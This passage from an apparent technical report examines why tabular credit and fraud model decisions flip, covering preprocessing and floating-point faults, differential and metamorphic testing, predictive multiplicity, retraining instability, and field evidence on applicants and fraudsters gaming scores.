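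The benchmarks also compare different sets of models. He and colleagues found that transformers resisted attack better than logistic regression or a plain neural network. In *TabularBench*, the undefended TabTransformer is the least robust of the five architectures on phishing. These findings are compatible because *TabularBench* compares TabTransformer with other specialised networks. Averaging its ranks from the two benchmarks would therefore have no clear meaning.

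Model rankings can change between datasets even when the tests follow the same rules. In Djilani and colleagues' tests, the random forest is more robust than XGBoost on the loan and phishing datasets but less robust on the intensive care dataset. A bank or hospital choosing between models would learn more by testing them all on its own data, with its own rules about which rows are feasible. It should attack each model both directly and with adversarial rows made against the others, then report the lowest accuracy, the false alarm rate and the result for random noise.

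## The same row under changed software or a retrained model

A prediction can also flip when the applicant's facts stay the same, because the lender has moved the model to other software or retrained it. These flips can look like the result of an attack even though no attacker is involved, so an auditor who starts by searching for adversarial rows may misread them.

### When software alters the values

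Before an application reaches the model, programs fill in blanks, turn categories into numbers, convert units and arrange columns. If the deployed system does any of this differently from the training code, the model scores a different row from the one the applicant submitted.

| Fault | Example | Effect on the row |
|---|---|---|
| Missing-value code | The data feed writes −999 for an unknown income, but the scorer expects a blank | The applicant seems to have the lowest income in the table |
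| Category encoding | Training numbered job types alphabetically, but the scorer numbers them in the order they arrive | An unemployed applicant may count as employed |
| Units | Training used euros, but the feed sends thousands of euros | An income of 30,000 becomes 30 |
| Column order | The feed swaps age and loan term | A 24-year-old who wants a 48-month loan becomes a 48-year-old who wants a 24-month loan |

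These faults often cause no error message. A range check would probably catch an income of 30 euros, but both values in the swapped row are plausible. Models that identify features only by position are especially vulnerable to swaps. In *XGBoost from JSON*, a guide in XGBoost's documentation, the model's only feature appears as "f0" because the training data had no column names.

The scorer also needs to be set to the value that marks missing data. If it is set to treat blanks as missing and receives −999, each tree follows the branch for low values instead of its default direction for missing ones. Even the correct missing-value code doesn't help if the model was never trained on blanks, as with the credit card model that scored a blank repayment status as if it were the best status.

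A developer can catch most of these faults with a small set of saved rows. The rows should include a blank value and every category, as the source system sends them, and each row should be saved with the score the model gave it at training time. After each software change, the deployed system should reproduce those scores.

### A value on the edge of a split

Even when every field is correct, two programs may store the same number differently. Computers can only approximate 0.1 in binary. The 64-bit approximation is accurate to about 17 digits, but the 32-bit one is about 0.1000000015. Suppose a tree stores a threshold of 0.1 in 32 bits and sends values below it to the left. A feature value of 0.1 stored in 64 bits is slightly below the threshold, so it goes left. If the value is first rounded to 32 bits, it equals the threshold and goes right.

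The outcome also depends on how the library treats equal values. According to *Tricky detail when converting a random forest from scikit-learn into ONNX*, the scikit-learn library rounds the feature to 32 bits and sends it left if it is less than or equal to the threshold. If the threshold stays in 64 bits, the same value can take either branch:

| Feature value 0.1 | Threshold 0.1 | Goes left if | Branch |
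|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 32-bit | below | Left |
| 32-bit | 32-bit | below | Right |
| 32-bit | 64-bit | below or equal | Right |
| 32-bit | 32-bit | below or equal | Left |

In an example from the XGBoost guide, half the rows in a table can take a different branch when another program runs the same tree. The tree has a single split, trained on 18 rows whose only feature is a date written as an eight-digit number, and is exported as text. XGBoost converts all data to 32-bit floating-point numbers, which represent every whole number exactly only up to 16,777,216. At the size of these dates, they can represent only even numbers, so 20180131 becomes 20180132. The tree's threshold is also 20180132, and only lower values go left. XGBoost therefore sends the nine rows with this date right, while a program that reads the exported tree but keeps the dates in 64 bits sends them left.

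The guide prints its results as log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The table converts them to probabilities.

| Date | Rows | True label | XGBoost | Exported tree, 64-bit dates | Exported tree, 32-bit dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20180130 | 6 | 1 | 0.455 | 0.626 | 0.626 |
| 20180131 | 9 | 0 | 0.265 | 0.626 | 0.419 |
| 20180134 | 3 | 0 | 0.265 | 0.419 | 0.419 |

The guide says that the scores agree once all numbers are 32-bit, but every comparison it prints still shows a mismatch. The remaining gap is 0.693 in log-odds for all 18 rows. This equals ln(12/6), and the table has 12 zeros and 6 ones. XGBoost has probably added a starting value based on the class shares, which the exported tree leaves out. The guide's example therefore seems to contain a second fault, unrelated to precision.

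Checking accuracy would not have revealed the export error. At a decision threshold of 0.5, XGBoost predicts 0 for every row and gets 12 of 18 right, while the exported tree with 32-bit dates and no starting value gets all 18 right. A developer testing an exported model should compare its scores with the original model's scores, not with the true labels.

### Why small rounding errors matter to trees

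ONNX is a common format for running a trained model outside the library that produced it. ONNX's *Issues when switching to float* explains that a small rounding error in the input changes a continuous function's output only slightly but can make a tree's output jump. Its demonstration, designed to provoke the problem, uses whole-number features, a scaling step and a regression tree of depth 10. The predictions of scikit-learn and the exported model differed by up to 191 in absolute terms and up to 432% in relative terms.

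Rounding the scaled values to 32 bits in scikit-learn didn't help, because the two programs still calculated the scaling in different precisions. When both scaled the values in 64 bits and rounded the result just before the tree, the largest gap fell to 0.00002.

Two programs can also disagree when they use the same precision but do the arithmetic differently. ONNX's *Discrepencies with StandardScaler* describes a scaling step that one program computes as x/y and another as x × (1/y). In 64-bit arithmetic, 49/49 is exactly 1 but 49 × (1/49) is 0.9999999999999999, so a split at 1 would separate the two results.

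Published advice about particular libraries is not always reliable. *Float precision at split boundaries* describes the thresholds in LightGBM, another boosted-tree library, as 32-bit numbers, while *Lightgbm, double, discrepencies* describes them as 64-bit and attributes differences after export to the mismatch with ONNX. Testing the installed version is safer than relying on either description.

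An income of 31,417.22 will rarely equal a threshold exactly. Ages, dates, round loan amounts and category codes match thresholds much more often, because many customers share the same few values. If a row takes the wrong branch in only one tree out of 500, the score will usually change very little. But many trees may split at the same common value, and then the row switches branches in all of them.

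### Comparing implementations

Differential testing means running the same input through two or more programs that should agree and examining any disagreement. It needs no true labels, which is useful because a model can make wrong predictions even when the software is correct.

Software faults are common enough to justify the effort. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) cites a study of 500 bug reports from three machine learning systems, in which about 22.6% of the bugs were incorrect implementations of an algorithm.

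Alebiosu, Srisakaokul and colleagues, in *Multiple-Implementation Testing of Supervised Learning Software*, tested 10 implementations of naive Bayes and 20 of k-nearest neighbours, ranging from student projects to established packages. Naive Bayes combines the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent within a class, and k-nearest neighbours takes a vote among the most similar training rows. They gave all implementations of the same algorithm the same training data and settings, and used the label that most of them predicted as the expected answer. The tests found five faults in the naive Bayes programs and four in the k-nearest neighbours programs.

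If six programs split three to three, the method treats the result as undecided. It can also flag the wrong program as faulty when most of the others make the same mistake.

Giving different programs equivalent settings is hard. Herbold and Tunkel (2022), in *Differential testing for machine learning*, matched algorithms across four libraries and found no algorithm with the same default settings in every implementation. In one case, a penalty of α on large weights had to be entered as 1/(2α) in one program and as α in the others. For a penalty of 10, the correct entry in that program is 0.05. A tester who entered 10 everywhere would make that program's penalty 200 times too weak and might report the resulting flips as a bug.

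Herbold and Tunkel ran 87 matched pairs of programs on the training and test halves of four small datasets, which made 696 comparisons:

| Output | Comparisons | Any difference | Statistically significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | 696 | 65.6% | 9.6% |
| Score | 432 | 72.4% | 32.6% |

Some of the flips were trivial, such as a score of 0.499 in one library and 0.501 in another, but others were large. For one kind of support vector machine, scikit-learn and Weka gave identical results, while Caret's version almost always differed significantly from both. There were so many differences that Herbold and Tunkel could not trace any of them to a specific bug. They suggest that experts might still look for significant differences in the predicted classes, but a test over a whole dataset can't show whether one applicant's prediction is correct.

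Part of the difficulty is that each library trained its own model, so legitimate differences in training could also change the predictions. An auditor with one flipped row can run a more precise test by scoring it with the same trained model in both programs. The outputs should then match, apart from rounding. For a tree ensemble, the auditor can list the leaf that the row reaches in each tree under both programs. Where the leaves differ, the split where the paths separate identifies the feature and usually the cause.

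### Changes that should not matter

Metamorphic testing, which *Scalability and Validation of Big Data Bioinformatics Software* traces to work by Chen and colleagues in 1998, needs only one program. The tester runs an input, changes it in a way that should have a known effect on the output, and runs it again. If the two outputs break the expected relation, the program has a bug. *Fault Detection Effectiveness of Metamorphic Relations Developed for Testing Supervised Classifiers* (2019) calls such relations a partial oracle, meaning they can show that something is wrong without supplying the right answer.

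Many of these checks are easy with a trained tree ensemble or neural network. A row should get the same score alone as in a batch of a thousand, before and after the developer saves and reloads the model, and when its named columns arrive in a different order. If the scorer converts cents to euros, a row with amounts in cents should get the same score as the same row in euros.

The relations that training code should satisfy depend on the algorithm. Multiplying every income by ten, in both the training data and the new rows, should leave an ordinary tree's predictions unchanged apart from rounding. The same change can legitimately alter the predictions of k-nearest neighbours, because income then counts for more in the distance between rows. Reordering the columns can change a random forest even with a fixed seed, because the same random draws now select different features. A broken relation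 is therefore evidence of a bug only if any correct version of the algorithm must satisfy it.

Xie, Ho and colleagues applied metamorphic testing to classifiers in *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing* (2011). According to *Machine Learning Testing*, their relations exposed 39 of 43 faults planted in Weka, but a tool generated those faults, and real ones may be harder to find. Xie and colleagues also concluded that good cross-validation results don't prove a classification program correct. The exported tree with perfect accuracy and a missing starting value is an example.

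### Equally accurate models, different decisions

Correct software can still produce different models from the same data. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) uses the term predictive multiplicity for cases where models with nearly the same accuracy make conflicting predictions.

They start from a baseline model h₀ with error rate R(h₀) on the training data. Any model h of the same type counts as a competitor if R(h) ≤ R(h₀) + ε. Here ε is a tolerance for extra errors, not an attacker's budget. They then define two measures over the n training rows:

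ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ max over competitors h of 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = max over competitors h of (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competitor. Discrepancy is the largest share of people whose predictions would change if the lender replaced the baseline with a single competitor.

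The small example has 100 data points, two yes/no features and four linear classifiers, A to D. Each row of the table stands for 25 identical data points.

| Features | True class | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | − | − | − | − | + |
| (0, 1) | + | + | + | − | + |
| (1, 0) | + | + | − | + | + |
| (1, 1) | − | + | − | − | − |

Each classifier gets 75 of the 100 rows right, and no linear classifier can do better. Any two of these classifiers disagree on 50 rows, so discrepancy is 50%. Ambiguity is 100%, because for every row, at least one equally accurate classifier would change the prediction.

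Accuracy does limit discrepancy. When two models disagree on a row with two possible classes, exactly one of them is wrong. The number of disagreements therefore can't exceed the two models' combined errors, which gives

discrepancy ≤ 2R(h₀) + ε.

The example reaches this limit, with 2 × 25% = 50%. For a model with a 5% error rate and a tolerance of 1%, the discrepancy is at most 11%.

Marx and colleagues calculated both measures for linear models on eight datasets about reoffending and missed court dates. Their method for ambiguity fixes the row and searches for the most accurate model that gives a different prediction, which is the reverse of the exact attack on tree ensembles.

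With a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% across the datasets. In the COMPAS data on rearrest for any crime, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. For one person, the baseline model predicted rearrest and a competing model did not, although both had error rates of 32.7% on the training data and 33.4% on the test data. In the data on violent crime, the predictions for 72.9% of African-Americans depended on the choice of model, compared with 37.2% of Caucasians.

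These prediction problems are difficult, with baseline error rates of 31% to 38%, so the figures shouldn't be applied to an accurate fraud model. The figures also come from a deliberate search for models that disagree. When Marx and colleagues simply fitted 1,100 ordinary logistic regressions with different penalties to the rearrest data, ambiguity was only 10% and discrepancy 7%. Even if a set of retrained models agrees on a row, there may still be a competing model that disagrees.

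*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends both measures, which count flipped predictions, to count people whose estimated risk changes by at least a chosen amount δ.

### How far retrained scores spread

Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, measured how individual predictions vary under ordinary retraining, without searching for models that disagree. They trained each kind of model 100 times and scored the same 10,000 test rows each time. In one set of runs, they drew a new training sample for every model. In the other, they kept the sample fixed and changed only the random seed, which sets a neural network's starting weights and the order in which it processes the training rows.

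For each person, they recorded the width of the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. They also recorded the decision flip rate, the share of all pairs of models that disagree about the decision. If k of B models predict the positive class, this rate is

2k(B − k) / (B(B − 1)).

With 100 models, a rate of 0.18 means that only 10 models give a different prediction from the other 90. An even split gives 0.505, the highest possible value.

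On simulated data with five features, the models had similar average accuracy, from 72.4% to 73.8%, when each was trained on a new sample of 500 rows. Their scores for individuals varied far more. The table shows the average width of that variation for people whose true risk was between 0.4 and 0.5.

| Model | New sample of 500 rows | New seed, same 500 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, deterministic training | 0.260 | 0 |
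| Neural network, one hidden layer | 0.389 | 0.107 |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 0.491 | 0.137 |

In this group, the effect of the seed is only about 28% as large as that of a new sample, although Miller and Blume describe the two as comparable. A bank that retrains with several seeds on the same data would therefore see only a small part of the variation. With training samples of 5,000 rows, the widths for new samples fell to about 0.08 for logistic regression and 0.13 to 0.15 for the networks.

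The study didn't include tree ensembles, so it can't show how much XGBoost would vary. In simulated data where the networks predict no better than logistic regression, their extra variation isn't offset by better accuracy. A lender whose network is clearly more accurate would have to weigh that accuracy against the variation.

*Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) tested whether averaging several models reduces how much predictions change between training samples, using scientific datasets. Deep ensembles, which average several separately trained networks, did not consistently reduce these changes, and neither did two forms of averaging that need less computation. One likely reason is that every network in such an ensemble learns from the same sample, so averaging removes some of the variation caused by random seeds but not the variation caused by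 the sample. The result may not carry over to ordinary business tables.

### Close to the boundary, or unstable?

A small change in score after retraining can flip a row near the decision threshold, but the size of the change matters as much as the distance to the threshold. For example, if a lender refuses applicants who score 0.30 or more, and each applicant's scores across retrained models follow a normal distribution, the chance of refusal depends on how far the applicant's mean score is from 0.30 relative to the standard deviation of those scores.

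| Applicant | Average score | Standard deviation across models | Models that accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.31 | 0.002 | Almost none |
| B | 0.31 | 0.05 | 42% |
| C | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.1% |

A and B are equally close to the threshold, but only B's decision depends much on retraining. C's score varies 50 times as much as A's, yet nearly every model refuses both.

Miller and Blume found the same pattern in GUSTO-I, a clinical trial of heart attack patients, 7% of whom died within 30 days. The neural networks' scores varied most among high-risk patients, far above the decision threshold of about 7% risk, so much of this variation didn't change any decision. A doctor who uses the score only to separate high-risk from low-risk patients could ignore that variation, but it would matter to one who ranks patients by estimated risk to allocate scarce beds.

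A point's distance from the decision boundary in feature space can also mislead. In the example from Marx and colleagues, classifier A's boundary can lie halfway between (0, 0) and the two neighbouring corners. The point (1, 1) is then about 1.06 from the boundary, three times as far as any other point. A search for the smallest change that flips each prediction would rank (1, 1) as the safest of the four points, but classifiers B, C and D all assign it to the other class.

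A row can also keep its prediction when the model is retrained and still be easy to flip with a small change to its values. If the data strongly support a split between a one-month and a two-month repayment delay, almost every retrained model will contain it. A customer with a one-month delay may then get the same decision from all of them, although one more month of delay would flip it in all of them.

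### Diagnosing one flipped row

Suppose a search has found a small change to an applicant's row that flips the decision. The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. The order also matters because a search for nearby rows on a faulty scorer would mostly show the effects of the fault.

| Test | Result | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat both predictions | They vary | Randomness in the scoring, or input data that change between runs |
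| 2. Compare implementations | Only one program shows the flip | Probably a software fault |
| 3. Check feasibility | The changed row can't exist | A guess outside the data, harmful only if the system accepts such rows |
| 4. Check the true label | The new prediction is right | A justified response to new facts, or a correction of an earlier error |
| | The new prediction is wrong | A model error, and a security weakness if someone can exploit it |
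| 5. Retrain | Most models show the same flip | A cause in the data, the features or the training method |
| | Few models do | A peculiarity of this model |
| 6. Search nearby rows | Many feasible rows flip | A broad weakness |
| | Only a narrow strip flips | A local irregularity |

The first test should use the saved model and the exact values it received, not rounded values copied from a screen. If the score changes between runs, the auditor has to stop or measure the variation before they can learn much from the other tests.

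Even if the programs agree in the second test, both may have received the same wrongly encoded row, so the auditor should trace the values back to the original application and run a few metamorphic checks. Disagreement can also be ambiguous. If one program gives 0.2999 and the other 0.3001, with a refusal threshold of 0.30, the software difference causes the mismatch, but a slight change in the applicant's data could flip the decision without it. Matching the programs' numerical precision fixes the mismatch but leaves the applicant just as close to the threshold.

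The test for feasibility should cover everything that could reach the model, including blanks and other errors from a broken data feed.

The true label is often the hardest to establish, because an altered applicant has no recorded outcome. The auditor can look at outcomes for real customers with similar values, but there may be few of them, and the lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Hall and Burt recommend comparing a complex model with a simple, trusted benchmark model. If the benchmark doesn't flip, the auditor has a reason to look more closely, but the benchmark may have missed a real pattern. When the label stays unknown, the auditor can report that the model is sensitive to the change, but not that it is wrong.

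For the retraining test, the auditor should vary both the seed and the training sample, then score both the original row and the changed one. If 95 of 100 models refuse the original row and accept the changed one, the flip probably reflects something the models learn from the data, and an attacker could probably find it with a surrogate model. If the models give different predictions for the original row, the change may have little to do with the flip. If none of the 100 models shows the flip, the true share of retrained models that would show it could still be as high as about 3%, and a deliberate search like that of Marx and colleagues might find an equally accurate model that does.

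An exact or gradient search around the row, with a random-noise control, can then measure how far the problem extends.

A flip that appears in only a few retrained models is still difficult to classify. It comes from chance in training, so a new model will probably not have it, but an attacker can exploit it until the lender replaces the current model. The new model may have different flips, so the lender should repeat the search after retraining instead of checking only the old row.

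## Evidence from deployed systems, field experiments and human reviewers

Researchers produced all the flips described so far, including the ones they tried on a live system. Evidence about what fraudsters and applicants do on their own comes from news reports, studies of welfare schemes and a field experiment in Kenya.

### Scores that people have gamed

Digital credit apps, which are widespread in Kenya, decide on small loans by scoring how applicants use their phones. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) retells a case that Bloomberg reported in 2015. A fraudster studied one lender's decisions for several months, used 30 SIM cards to generate data and worked out how the lender's algorithms behaved. He then took $30,000 in one day and vanished.

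This was a black-box attack, but perhaps not one covered by the benchmarks above. The fraudster may have invented convincing customers instead of altering a refused one. Most attack experiments limit the distance from a prototype row, which an invented customer doesn't have.

Researchers have measured manipulation in welfare schemes. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the same paper, cites a study of Colombia, where local officials learned the rule that decided who qualified for a benefit programme. The resulting manipulation was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget, and anecdotes described families hiding assets and even borrowing children. In Indonesia, people under-reported flat-screen televisions by 16% in a follow-up survey after a census had asked about them. Eligibility rules like these need not involve machine learning,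 but they also turn a row of facts into a decision that people want to influence.

Some responses are harder to classify. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people named getting larger digital loans among their top five reasons for saving in mobile money accounts. Someone who saves to qualify for a loan may also become better able to repay it.

Björkegren and colleagues also state that digital lenders increasingly face fraud from manipulation, but they cite only two reports, from 2015 and 2017, which are weak evidence of a trend. A production system accepted some of the transactions that Cartella and colleagues altered. This shows that such a system can fail, but not that any fraudster has made it fail.

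### No gradients found

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), by Apruzzese and colleagues, drew on a collaboration between industry and academia. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify any attacker who computed gradients to craft a real attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites them for the same conclusion about network intrusion, and for the view that the most practical attacks are blind, meaning simple changes that require no queries and no knowledge of the model.

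Intruders can't see a deployed detector's gradients, its operators don't design it to answer outsiders' queries, and its features constrain one another. These obstacles are real, but they also strengthen the 2026 paper's case against expensive defences, which creates an incentive to stress them.

The absence of known gradient attacks is also limited evidence that fraudsters don't use them, because a defender who logs a suspicious payment sees its values but not how the fraudster chose them. The same payment could come from a gradient computed on a surrogate model, a genetic search or a lucky guess.

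Research has concentrated on the more elaborate methods. Dyrmishi and colleagues limited their review to attacks with a principled adversarial formulation, which excluded merely random changes, so its 53 studies provide little evidence about blind attacks. Some benchmarks include random-noise controls, which are closer to what an uninformed attacker might try.

### One payment changes several columns

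A fraudster controls a payment but not the whole row that the model scores, because the bank's software adds columns calculated from earlier payments, such as the number and total value of a card's payments in the last hour. Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) included this calculation in an attack on a card fraud model in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*. Most of them worked at Feedzai, which sells fraud detection software.

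Suppose payments of 400, 300 and 400 euros were made with a stolen card at 13:10, 13:30 and 13:50, and the fraudster now wants to spend 100 euros at 14:00. Each alternative to that payment changes more than one column.

| Fraudster's choice | Amount | Payments in last hour | Total in last hour | Average in last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay as planned | 100 | 4 | 1,200 | 300 |
| Halve the amount | 50 | 4 | 1,150 | 287.50 |
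| Wait until 14:40 | 100 | 2 | 500 | 250 |
| Use a new card | 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

An attack on the finished columns could reduce the count to 1 and leave the total at 1,200, which is impossible when the only payment is 100 euros. A rule linking the columns would catch that error, but a row can satisfy every such rule and still be out of the attacker's reach. Melo and colleagues give the example of raising a card's 24-hour count from 5 to 12. The attacker would have to move other payments into that period, and each move would alter other rows.

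Switching to another type of card, which Kireev and colleagues price at $20, changes one visible column. In a system with card histories, the switch would also reset the counts attached to the old card. An accepted payment then becomes part of the history for the next one.

Melo and colleagues therefore search over changes to the payment and then update the calculated columns. Changing the amount is easy because the software can subtract the old amount from the total and add the new one. Changing the time is harder because other payments enter or leave the window. For large groups, such as all payments to one merchant in a month, they look up the average value at the new hour, which a single payment barely affects. For small groups, they train a regression model to predict the new values from the original row and the length of the delay.

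Melo and colleagues also interviewed fraud experts to help set a cost for each kind of change, on a scale where the most extreme combination is 100. The cost is 3 for changing network details, 4 for changing location, up to 18 for shifting the time and up to 26 for changing the amount. A new card number has a cost of 33, or 49 if all the card's other details change too. They call these values illustrative.

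They then applied adversarial training to a boosted tree model, attacking only fraudulent payments, until its performance on attacked validation data stabilised. They report that moderate attacks reduced an undefended model's performance by about 30%, and the most aggressive ones reduced it to the level of random guessing. Adversarial training prevented these losses but lowered performance by 4% to 7% when there were no attacks.

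That trade is worthwhile only if fraudsters attack often enough. If performance means the share of fraud caught, and training fully prevents the 30% loss, training improves overall performance once moderate attacks make up roughly 12% to 19% of fraud. More aggressive attacks would lower that threshold. The payments in the study were real, but the company's researchers simulated the attacks, so the study can't show what share of real fraud involves them.

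### Paying people to change their scores

Björkegren and colleagues recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use. The app imitated digital credit, but financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans. Instead, the app paid participants according to predictions of their income, intelligence or other characteristics.

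This design avoids a common doubt about whether changing a row also changes its true label. Participants had described themselves in a survey when they joined, and sending fewer texts doesn't make anyone richer. If the predicted income rises because someone texts less, the new prediction has no justification.

In control weeks, participants earned a fixed amount however they used their phones. In other weeks, the app paid them for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. From their responses, the researchers estimated what each behaviour costs to change. If a participant changes it by n actions a week, the model assumes

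cost = ½ × c × n².

If each action pays β cents, the most profitable change for an average participant is then n = β/c. The last column below applies the cost formula to 20 extra actions a week.

| Behaviour | Estimated c, in cents | Cost of 20 more a week |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | $0.07 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | $0.07 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | $0.96 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | $2.22 |
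| People who text the participant | 6.04 | $12.08 |

Received texts are almost as cheap to increase as sent ones, presumably because people reply. Some of the highest estimates make no sense as prices. The same formula gives a cost of about $15,500 for lengthening one's average call by one second. This probably means that payments had no measurable effect on call length, since the method produces higher cost estimates when the response is weak.

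If everyone changed their behaviour by the same amount, the researchers could subtract that amount and lose no accuracy. But participants at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation twice as easy as those at the 10th. The manipulation-aware rule therefore minimises the average of

[y − α − Σₖ βₖ(xₖ + γβₖ/cₖ)]²,

where y is the payment the person should receive, α a constant, xₖ their natural level of behaviour k, and γ their gaming ability. An ordinary rule leaves out the term γβₖ/cₖ, so it assumes that people won't respond.

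The ordinary rule for predicting income deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. Given the estimated cost of texting, an average participant should respond by sending about 11 fewer texts a week. The manipulation-aware rule cut the deduction to 0.107 cents, so the average participant should send only three fewer.

That rule also deducted 0.121 cents for each text sent or received in the evening. A participant who skipped one evening text would gain 0.228 cents, because one action changes several features, as with the card payments, and the message counts in both columns. The cost model treats the two columns as separate behaviours because the researchers couldn't estimate most links between behaviours precisely and set them to zero.

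In the final stage, the app used complete rules, which it either kept secret or disclosed along with a calculator that showed how much each change would earn. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in the weekly payment, averaged over all the rules.

| Condition | Ordinary rules | Manipulation-aware rules |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, no incentive to manipulate | $3.66 | $3.74 |
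| Rule secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When participants knew the rules, the manipulation-aware rules had an 11% smaller error than the ordinary ones. The difference of $0.51 is about 2.4 times its standard error if the two estimates are independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Disclosure raised the ordinary rules' error by 23%, while the disclosed manipulation-aware rules had an error only 9% above that of the secret ordinary rules.

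The result for income alone is much weaker. With disclosure, the errors were $3.68 and $3.48, a difference smaller than its standard error. Ten extra calls a week earned only about six cents under the ordinary rule, so participants had little reason to make them. Phone use also explained only about 3% of the variation in income. Paying everyone the same amount would have given an error of roughly $3.62, about the same as the ordinary rule's error with disclosure.

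The cost model was also better at designing rules than at forecasting the damage. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed ordinary rules, far above the actual $4.64. This may be because a few participants with very low estimated costs could have changed their behaviour much more than they did.

### Secrecy, retraining and surveys

Keeping the rule secret worked well in the experiment. When participants knew only what the app was trying to predict, 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction, compared with 75.4% when they could see the rule. But each challenge lasted only a week, while the fraudster in the Bloomberg case had several months and 30 SIM cards, so the experiment is better evidence about ordinary customers than about a determined attacker.

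Lenders often combine secrecy with regular retraining. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case in which this approach fails. An ordinary rule had a mean squared error of 0.25 on its training data and 4,198 once the simulated people responded to it. Retraining on their new behaviour cut the error to 1,491. But when a feature's weight fell, people stopped manipulating it, so the next retrained model relied on it again and the error rose to 4,215. The manipulation-aware rule had an error of 6.86. The researchers chose settings that made manipulation very harmful, so these numbers don't estimate what a real lender would lose.

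Asking people about costs is cheaper than running a randomised experiment. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026) tests rules based on answers to hypothetical questions. The answers implied that c is only 1.4 times as high for calls as for texts, compared with 14 times in the experiment. Even so, the survey-based rule for income achieved about 80% of the predicted improvement from using the experimental costs, though the rule for intelligence achieved none. A bank could start with a survey but would need to test the features with the largest weights.

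### Would a reviewer notice?

A feasible row can still look odd to someone who knows the business. For example, a slightly higher income may break no formal rule but look suspicious beside the applicant's job or declared expenses. Dyrmishi and colleagues call a row plausible if it seems realistic and coherent, particularly to a human observer or domain expert.

Several experiments described above use substitutes for this judgement. *TabAttackBench* and Itzhakev and colleagues use outlier detectors, while Cartella and colleagues assume which features staff check. Feedzai's experts helped decide what a change would cost a fraudster, which is a different question from whether the altered payment would look genuine.

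A fair test would mix real and altered rows and ask reviewers to flag suspicious ones without telling them how many to expect. The share of real rows they flag matters as much as the share of altered ones, because reviewers who flag 60% of altered rows but also 50% of real ones can barely tell the two apart. Reviewers should also have the documents and account history they use at work, since an altered row may look normal until someone compares it with a payslip.

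The need to make an altered row look plausible protects a system only if someone checks the row. Many fraud systems send only high-scoring payments to staff, so an attack that lowers the score enough avoids human review.

### Rare, undetected or undisclosed

Gradient attacks may be missing from the public record because fraudsters have easier options. Melo and colleagues note that fraudsters often have several stolen cards. Switching cards takes less skill than training a surrogate model, and it resets much of the history that would have looked suspicious.

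Successful attacks may also go unrecognised. The bank records an approved payment, then reclassifies it as a missed fraud if the cardholder complains. Every fraud model misses some fraud, and the bank can't tell from the row alone whether the fraudster planned the error or was lucky. The lender in the Bloomberg case lost $30,000 in a day, which is hard to overlook, but the same loss spread over a year of small loans could easily have passed for ordinary defaults.

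Companies that recognise an attack have reasons not to disclose it, since publicity could worry customers and help imitators. I therefore think the lack of confirmed gradient attacks is moderate evidence that attackers prefer simpler methods, but very weak evidence that deployed models are hard to evade.

A lender can look for manipulation in its own records without knowing the method used. One sign is a series of nearly identical applications in which one value changes until the system approves. Another is an unexpected cluster of applicants just on the accepted side of the threshold. Honest applicants can produce both patterns, for example by asking for a smaller loan after a refusal, so the lender should check whether these applicants later default more often than their scores predict. Transfer attacks would leave no series of attempts, but enough successful attacks would still raise the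 default rate.
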